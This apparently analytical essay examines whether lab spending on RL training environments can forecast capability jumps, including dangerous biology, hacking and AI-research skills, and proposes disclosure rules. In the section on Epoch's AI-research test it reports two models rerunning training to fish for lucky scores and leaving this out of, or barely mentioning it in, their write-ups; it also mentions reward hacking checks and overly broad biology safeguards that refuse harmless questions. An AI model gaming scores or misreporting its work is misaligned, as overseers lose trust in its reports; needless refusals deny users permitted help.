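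| Domain | Actual gain | Gain expected from trend | Gain left after subtracting trend and 0.2 | Actual rank | Difference in rank (d) | d² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance | 1.10 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Office work | 1.05 | 0.40 | 0.45 | 2 | −1 | 1 |
| Hacking | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Medicine | 0.55 | 0.30 | 0.05 | 4 | −1 | 1 |
| Coding | 0.60 | 0.50 | −0.10 | 5 | 0 | 0 |

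Spearman's rank correlation measures how well the two rankings agree. It is 1 if they are identical and −1 if one is the reverse of the other:

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² ÷ (n(n² − 1))

Here n is the number of domains and Σd² is the sum of the last column. The forecast scores 1 − (6 × 4) ÷ (5 × 24) = 0.8. Without the adjustment for transfer, it would score 0.6. The general improvement of 0.2 does not affect either score, because subtracting the same amount from every domain leaves the order unchanged. A ranking is therefore a fairly safe forecast when a lab might also be improving its base model.

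Five domains can come out in only 120 different orders, so a high score can easily arise by chance. One order matches the forecast exactly, and four others differ only by swapping two neighbours, which gives a correlation of 0.9. A forecaster who guessed at random would therefore score at least 0.9 in 5 of 120 cases (about 4%), at least 0.8 in 8 cases (7%), and at least 0.6 in 21 cases (17.5%). One release provides very little evidence, particularly if several people are making forecasts and only the successful one gets attention.

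### Forecasting jumps

A ranking doesn't tell anyone whether a jump is likely at all. For that, the forecaster has to give a probability for each domain, and the Brier score measures how far the probabilities were from what happened:

Brier score = average of (probability − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 if the domain jumped and 0 if it didn't, and lower scores are better. Suppose the forecaster's registered definition of a jump was a gain of at least 0.4 after the two subtractions. By that definition, finance and office work jumped, and the other three domains didn't. For comparison, suppose a fifth of domains had jumped in past releases. Someone who knew only this base rate would have given every domain a 20% chance of jumping.

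| Domain | Forecast | Jumped? | Squared error of forecast | Squared error of base rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 50% | Yes | 0.25 | 0.64 |
| Finance | 40% | Yes | 0.36 | 0.64 |
| Medicine | 20% | No | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Hacking | 20% | No | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Coding | 10% | No | 0.01 | 0.04 |
| Average | | | 0.14 | 0.28 |

The forecast's score of 0.14 is half the base rate's. If there had been no jump, the same forecast would have scored worse than the base rate, 0.10 against 0.04. Forecasters who raise their probabilities whenever a vendor announces a funding round will score worse than the base rate in most quarters, and can make up for it only by predicting real jumps.

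The first few sets of probabilities would have to come from judgment, because there is no record of how often a given rise in spending led to a jump. Even the base rate of jumps is uncertain, since nobody seems to have applied one definition of a jump to many domains and releases. A useful first project would be to calculate that rate from old benchmark scores, which could be done without any spending data.

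### Cause or symptom?

If labs buy environments where their unreleased models have already started to succeed, the purchases are partly a result of progress. They could still improve a forecast, but they would be poor evidence that spending more would produce more progress.

Economists have studied a similar problem with venture capital, the money that investors put into young companies. In *Venture Capital and Innovation*, Hirukawa and Ueda (2011) used data on 19 US manufacturing industries from 1968 to 2001 to test whether past investment helped predict an industry's productivity growth, after accounting for its past productivity growth. They also tested whether past productivity growth helped predict investment. The first test is very close to asking whether spending on environments improves on a trend baseline.

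The clearer evidence was that investment followed productivity growth. There was some evidence that investment came first, but only for companies' first funding rounds. When first-round investment rose by 1% of an industry's research budget, productivity growth was about 0.1 percentage points higher two years later. Later rounds, which made up most of the investment, had no significant effect on productivity growth.

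The results also depend on how one measures innovation. *Venture Capital and Industrial ''Innovation''*, an earlier study by Ueda and Hirukawa, found that venture capital increased the number of patents but not productivity growth. Their 2011 paper tested the timing and found no evidence that venture capital led to patents. Geronikolaou and Papachristou (2007) found that patents led to venture capital in Europe, and not the reverse.

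An investment boom makes the amounts even harder to interpret. In Hirukawa and Ueda's data, inflation-adjusted venture investment rose from $3.2 billion in 1995 to $22.7 billion in 2000. Productivity grew by 2.3% in 1995 and 1.8% in 2000, then fell by 1% in 2001. The large funding rounds of 2026 could similarly reflect enthusiasm for AI in general. To allow for this, a forecaster could use each domain's share of all environment funding instead of its dollar total.

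An outsider could partly test whether buying environments causes a jump in capability or is only a sign of one that was already coming. They could run the latest public model many times on tasks from several domains and pick two domains with similar pass rates. If labs then buy environments for only one of the two, and the next model improves much more in that domain, the purchases look more like a cause. The control is imperfect because labs can see the results of unreleased models and may know that the domain was about to improve anyway.

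### When the benchmark and the training have the same source

Some vendors, such as Halluminate, make both environments and benchmarks, so the two can appear together. A researcher told Barber and Denain that the people best at making training tasks are probably those who create popular benchmarks. If models from a vendor's customers later score well on its benchmark, the reason may just be that the benchmark resembles their training.

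The best protection is to use a test that existed before the spending began, or one whose tasks are private and come from someone else. A forecaster who could choose the test afterwards would be right almost every time, because results vary so much between tests. GPT-5.4 scored much higher than GPT-5.2 on OpenAI's banking test, for example, but only slightly higher on Handshake's.

People also tend to measure progress best in the fields that interest them. In Hirukawa and Ueda's data, productivity in the computer industry grew by about 11% a year, while 17 of the other 18 industries averaged roughly 1% or less. Computers did improve quickly, but the US Census Bureau, with help from IBM, had also made a special effort to measure improvements in their quality, which it had not done on a large scale for any other industry. AI has the same bias, because a domain that attracts money usually gets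 new benchmarks too, so a jump there is more likely to be noticed than one in a field like railway scheduling. Choosing the domains in advance helps only if they include some that attract little interest.

### What happens once people watch the indicator

If investors, journalists or governments relied on a public index of environment spending, sellers would have a reason to influence it. A startup could describe the same office tasks as "legal" one month and "healthcare" the next, or announce a partnership that involves little work. Labs could respond by hiding their purchases, much as several did when they stopped buying from Scale AI.

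A forecaster could give more weight to evidence that is hard to fake. Revenue from finished work is better evidence than a planned budget, and independent reports that several labs are buying are better than one seller's customer count. The forecaster could also calculate the forecast with and without figures that come only from sellers, and publish both versions. If the version with sellers' figures was consistently less accurate, the forecaster could stop using those figures.

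### What patents suggest about counting effort

Benson and Magee (2015), in *Quantitative Determination of Technological Improvement from Patent Data*, provide the closest test of whether a measure of effort can predict technical progress. They studied 28 technologies, including solar power and genome sequencing. For each, they estimated k, the yearly rate of improvement, from the formula:

performance = starting performance × e^(k × years)

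The estimates of k ranged from 0.03, at which performance doubles about every 23 years, to 0.65, at which it doubles about every 13 months. Benson and Magee then compared k with ten measures based on US patents from 1976 to 2013.

Benson and Magee used the number of patents in a field as a measure of effort, but it was a poor guide to k. The correlation was 0.33, which accounts for only about 11% of the variation between technologies and was not statistically significant (p = 0.085). The best measure, the average number of times other patents cited a patent within three years of its publication, had a correlation of 0.76. This correlation changed little when they repeatedly split the 28 technologies into random halves, while the one for the number of patents varied much more. The strongest measures also worked with patent data that stopped up to 12 years earlier.

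*Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies* (Magee, 2020) extends the approach to 1,757 technologies that cover 97% of US patents. The estimated rates range from 1.9% a year for hair and wrinkle removal to 228.8% for some network software, and they depend little on how many patents a field has. Because the rates are themselves estimated from patent data, they aren't an independent check on the approach.

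If environments work like patents, total spending would be a weak predictor, and a forecaster would do better to look for signs that the environments are useful. The nearest equivalent of early citations might be repeat orders, or several labs buying the same product within a few months. Vendors sometimes hint at both, but nobody publishes this information systematically. The comparison is also limited because Benson and Magee explained why some technologies improve faster than others over decades, not when one will suddenly depart from its trend.

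Their result does help estimate how long a test would take. Suppose spending predicts gains about as well as the number of patents did, with a typical correlation of 0.33. By chance alone, Spearman's correlation has a standard deviation of 1 ÷ √(n − 1), where n is the number of domains. That is 0.5 for five domains and 0.33 for ten. For an 80% chance of distinguishing a correlation of 0.33 from chance at the usual 5% level, a forecaster would need about 15 releases with five domains, or seven with ten. If spending predicted gains as well as early citations did, with a correlation of 0.76, three releases would be enough with five domains.

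OpenAI alone released five of the models discussed earlier between August 2025 and April 2026, so 15 releases from several labs might take only about a year. But they wouldn't be 15 independent tests, because one purchase can affect several models from the same lab, and different labs buy from the same vendors. A forecast that was right by luck for one release would often be right for the next as well. Two or three years of registered forecasts is probably a more realistic minimum.

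## What warning could the spending give of dangerous capabilities?

Spending on environments could help safety evaluators decide which dangerous capability to test next, but it would be weak evidence that models were about to gain it. Hardly anyone advertises environments for training models to cause harm, so an evaluator would have to watch spending on legitimate work that uses the same skills. In biology, some of that spending is visible, though it may buy little training. In AI research, labs can do most of the work in-house, where outsiders can't see it.

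### Choosing the next test

An evaluator needs tests that current models mostly fail, but models soon learn to pass them. When Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview, no public exploit benchmark was hard enough to show its full gain. New tests also take a long time to write. Handshake paid for about 57 hours of bankers' time for each task in its banking benchmark. If a biology test needed as much expert work per task, 100 tasks would take 5,700 hours, or about a year of full-time work for three people. A purchased environment probably affects a released model within two to twelve months, so an evaluator who started at the first sign of spending might only just finish in time.

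Spending could also help an evaluator decide how hard to make the test. Labs mostly buy tasks that their models already solve occasionally, and after training the models may solve most of them. A test at that level would soon be too easy, so it would be better to write long tasks that no model can finish yet and give credit for each step. The UK AI Security Institute's simulated attack on a company network works this way, so it showed progress before any model had completed the attack.

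### Why the signs are indirect

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* lists three kinds of capability that the company tracks because they could cause severe harm, and it describes a benefit of each. Biological and chemical skills could lead to cures or weapons. Cybersecurity skills help both defenders and attackers. AI that improves AI would speed up useful research but make the systems harder to control.

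The same training can support beneficial or harmful work. An environment that rewards a model for working out why an experiment failed would be useful both to a vaccine researcher and to someone trying to grow a pathogen. An evaluator who sees a lab buy that environment can tell which skill may improve, but not whether anyone intends harm.

| Dangerous capability | Legitimate work that uses similar skills | Spending an outsider might see |
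|---|---|---|
| Helping to make a biological weapon | Planning experiments and finding out why they failed | Robotic laboratories, partnerships with drug companies, hiring of biologists |
| Breaking into computer systems | Long programming jobs | Coding environments |
| Automating AI research | Machine-learning engineering | A few purchases of machine-learning tasks |

A model can gain dangerous capabilities even if the lab buys nothing that looks dangerous. When Moonshot removed the security material from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training, the model kept at least two thirds of its gain in exploiting software flaws.

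### Biology

The most visible spending is on physical laboratories. Kourabi and Patel describe Periodic Labs, a company that wants to train an AI scientist on its own experiments. Its model proposes an idea, tries it in a rough simulation and then in more accurate ones, and finally has it tested in the laboratory, where the result becomes the reward. Periodic seems to work mostly on materials, which are also the focus of the automated laboratory that Google DeepMind planned to start in 2026, so neither is a strong sign of progress in biology.

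Medra is closer to a seller of biology environments. It plans to build a laboratory where hundreds of robots would run biological experiments, and to supply the data to companies that train models. Mercor and its competitors can recruit biologists but don't have laboratories. A large contract between Medra and a leading AI lab would be a fairly clear warning sign, but no such contract seems to be public.

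OpenAI has done some laboratory work itself, in which GPT-5 proposed changes to a protocol, read the results and proposed further changes without a person making decisions in between. OpenAI had to set up basic robots to run the experiments. A model can learn from results in this way without any change to its weights, so the demonstration is better evidence that OpenAI is interested in biology than that it is training models on laboratory experiments.

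Anthropic's partnership with Benchling is probably a weaker sign. Kourabi and Patel think Anthropic is mainly trying to speed up drug development and approval, which involve a lot of documents. Drafting a clinical trial report has little in common with making a weapon. They think each company may eventually move into the other's area, so an evaluator would want to know if Anthropic started running experiments.

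Physical experiments are an expensive way to train a model. At $32,000 for 64 rollouts of one task, $1 million pays for about 31 tasks. A coding task might cost $500 to buy and, on Mechanize's assumptions, $480 to attempt 64 times, so $1 million pays for about 1,000. A model that gets only one reward at the end of a long experiment also has little to learn from. Published results help less than one might hope, because papers often disagree even on basic questions.

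Labs can get around some of this by rewarding individual steps. Kourabi and Patel point out that OpenAI already uses rubrics to grade open-ended research tasks in its FrontierScience test. A biologist could write a similar rubric for a plan that nobody carries out, and a lab could train on thousands of such plans for the price of a small robotic laboratory. Written tasks may also matter more for safety, since good advice alone could be a lot of help to someone who wanted to misuse biology. So the most visible spending may be a poor guide to the risk.

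A lab might not have to buy anything. Google DeepMind trained AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, on a public database of about 170,000 structures, so anyone tracking purchases would have had no warning of it.

Evaluations so far have raised growing concern but shown no clear jump in capability. In April 2026, Anthropic judged that Mythos Preview was better at biology than its predecessors but that the overall risk was about the same. It thought the risk from entirely new biological or chemical weapons would stay low even if it released the model to everyone, though it was very unsure. Two months later, it found that Claude Mythos 5 was no substitute for experts. But according to *Behold Mythos!*, Anthropic found it "difficult to say" whether people with undergraduate-level technical knowledge could misuse the model. In July, OpenAI rated GPT-5.6 "High" for biology on its own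 risk scale.

Kourabi and Patel had reported in January that Anthropic was increasing its work on biology. An evaluator who acted on their report would have had five months to prepare a better test of how much a model helps people with limited training, a question Anthropic couldn't answer in June. But these models also improved at almost everything else, so there is no way to tell whether training on biology contributed much to their improvement in biology.

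### AI research

Little spending on environments for AI research is visible beyond Google DeepMind's purchases and Prime Intellect's bounties, because labs have their own experts.

Labs also have plenty of material for building training tasks. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in September, reports that the company's coding agents were doing 3.1 workdays of work for every workday by a human researcher. Researchers stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. A lab could turn such sessions into training tasks and use the researchers' corrections to identify what went wrong. OpenAI doesn't say that it does this, and outsiders would have no way to see it.

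Realistic tasks can be as expensive as biology experiments. OpenRSI, a project building public environments for AI research, has a sample task in which an agent tries to improve how a model is pretrained. One run uses 18,432 hours on an Nvidia H100 chip. Sixty-four rollouts of this one task would use about 1.2 million hours and cost about $2.4 million at $2 an hour. Labs presumably train mostly on much smaller experiments and hope that the skills carry over.

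*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports the best public test of whether AI can do research from start to finish. Epoch AI asked GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 to each invent a new method for the later stages of training. Each model had 3,000 GPU-hours and no internet access. Epoch compared the results with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a recent method in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Neither model had seen the SDPO paper.

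On a generous reading, Sol achieved 35% of SDPO's gain. That fell to 15% after Epoch accounted for Sol's method slowing down training and excluded gains that broke the spirit of the task. Fable 5's method did not improve performance. Both models had rerun almost the same training many times to get a better score by luck. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved copies of the model), but it barely mentioned the reruns in its write-up, and Sol left them out of its own.

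The test also went out of date almost immediately. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 came out before Epoch had finished, and the SDPO paper was probably in both models' training data. Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding SDPO from memory, but still fell short of the original. To repeat the test fairly, Epoch will need thousands more GPU-hours and a discovery that isn't in the next models' training data, so a few months' notice would be particularly useful.

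*AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* draws a similar conclusion from two case studies. Agents worked for six days on the central question of an unpublished paper, and the paper's authors then graded the results. The agents did all the engineering without help, but the authors rejected both pieces of research.

AI does much better on smaller pieces of research. According to OpenAI's figures from November, reported in Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026), agents working without help finished 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours. But they failed 75% of complex coding tasks for inference software, which runs a finished model. In a pilot experiment described in METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), researchers had eight hours to make a training program run faster. Those who used Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what others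 achieved in eight with Opus 4.6.

This is roughly what one would expect if labs had trained on research tasks with quick, automatic scoring, though they haven't published enough to confirm it. An evaluator shouldn't wait for full automation, because METR has already attributed most of Anthropic's faster progress to AI, even though Fable 5 could not invent a useful training method by itself. Anthropic's own threshold is AI that would compress two years of progress into one. In April it concluded that Mythos Preview did not meet that threshold, but with less confidence than for any earlier model.

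### What developers disclose now

System cards, the reports that developers publish with their models, contain very little about training. The card for Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 lists the same broad sources as the one for Mythos Preview, and the GPT-5.6 card is just as general. An evaluator can't learn from these cards whether a lab trained its model on ten biology tasks or ten thousand.

Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) describes how the company checked its environments for scoring mistakes and opportunities for reward hacking before training Mythos Preview. Anthropic found and fixed many problems but missed some. It also looked for environments that might teach a model to seek power and found nothing worrying. The account of these checks doesn't give the number of environments or the kinds of work they cover. Anthropic removed some text to protect its intellectual property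 but planned to show the full version to some outside reviewers.

European law requires developers to publish a summary of the content they used for training. The summary concentrates on where the data came from, because one of its main purposes is to help copyright holders enforce their rights. The EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio, Schaake and colleagues, 2025), which companies can choose to sign, is more promising. Signatories must give the EU's AI Office a report on each model's risks before selling the model, as the law firm BCLP explains. The report must describe, at a high level, the training method and data, and how they differ from those of the company's earlier models. A sudden increase in biology training would seem to belong there, but a company could probably satisfy the code with a paragraph that never mentions biology.

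California's SB 53 requires less on this point. Large developers must publish a safety framework and report their assessments of catastrophic risk when they release a new model, but they do not have to provide a breakdown of training data or environments. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* responds to that law and also serves as the company's public summary for the EU code.

### What they could disclose

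A useful disclosure could fit on one page. The developer would report each domain's share of RL computing, its number of tasks, and the change in both since the last model. Computing is a better measure than dollars because it includes training on environments the developer built itself. The developer could send exact figures to a government body and publish only broad ranges. The numbers below are invented.

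| Domain | Confidential: share of RL computing | Confidential: change in computing since last model | Public version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 1.8% | 6 times as much | 1–5%, up sharply |
| AI research | 14% | 1.4 times as much | 10–25%, up |
| Long coding tasks | 38% | 1.1 times as much | 25–50%, little change |

In this example, an evaluator would look at biology first because it has grown the most, even though it has the smallest share. The categories would need agreed definitions, because otherwise a lab could label its biology tasks "general science". Epoch AI has already divided AI research into more than sixty tasks, and OpenAI has used that list to sort what its agents do.

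OpenAI's September report shows how it divided RL computing between its largest models, which it calls Astra-class, and the rest. In one week in August, after new security restrictions, computing for Astra-class models fell by 59.2%. Computing for other models rose by 17.2%, which offset about 85% of the drop. If a lab can move that much computing in a week, a report published only with each new model may come too late to help much, and quarterly reports would be better.

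There are also precedents for confidential disclosure. When METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI answered a set of questions about risk under a non-disclosure agreement. In return, OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve what METR published. This condition is awkward for an independent evaluator, but it would matter less if the information were used to choose tests, because the UK AI Security Institute, for example, could start writing a biology test without telling anyone why.

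OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) proposes that American developers share measurements of AI's role in AI research with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body, and that certified outside assessors check them. The proposal doesn't mention a breakdown of training by domain, but the same arrangement could cover one. The breakdown would need to be checked because a lab could leave things out. An auditor could compare it with the lab's computing records. Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part II)* makes the same point about the need for checks on labs' safety plans. It notes that people trust Walmart's published income because auditors examine the accounts, but nobody does the same for an AI lab's plans.

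Labs have a good reason for secrecy, since a rival that saw a sixfold rise in biology training might copy it. Even confidential reports could be stolen. Hackers have already taken training records from Mercor, and a government office with every lab's figures would be a more tempting target. Still, a table of percentages would reveal much less than the environments themselves. Confidential reporting seems worth the risk to me, because it would give evaluators most of the benefit and competitors very little.

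Evaluators would also understand their own results better. If a lab had trained a model on tasks much like those in an evaluator's test, a high score might reflect only that training.

### False alarms and misses

A false alarm is fairly cheap if all it leads to is another test. Suppose a test costs $2 million to build, and having it ready when a dangerous capability jumps prevents $50 million of harm on average. The test is then worth building whenever

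p × $50 million > $2 million

where p is the chance of a jump. That is any chance above 4%, so even weak evidence from spending would be enough.

Suppose evaluators follow 20 dangerous capabilities, of which two will jump next year. Spending on environments points to five of the 20, including one of the two that will jump. New tests for those five cost the evaluators $10 million and catch one jump, while the other four warnings are false alarms. Testing five capabilities chosen at random would catch half as many jumps on average.

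The other jump is among the 15 capabilities that spending didn't point to. Each has about a 7% chance of being the one that jumps, which is also above 4%, so the evaluators should test them too if they have enough money and staff. Spending can help them decide what to test first, but low spending is a bad reason to stop testing a capability. Evaluators who had stopped testing hacking because nobody was buying security environments would have been unprepared for Mythos Preview.

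False alarms do much more harm if they lead to restrictions on a model. Mowshowitz, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, complains that Fable 5's safeguards send a "sometimes comically" broad range of biology questions to the weaker Opus 4.8. Anthropic did this because it was worried about misuse, but biologists with harmless questions get the weaker model too. A rise in biology spending would be a good reason to build a test that shows which questions are actually dangerous, but a poor reason to add more restrictions of this kind, since the money might be going into clinical trial paperwork.
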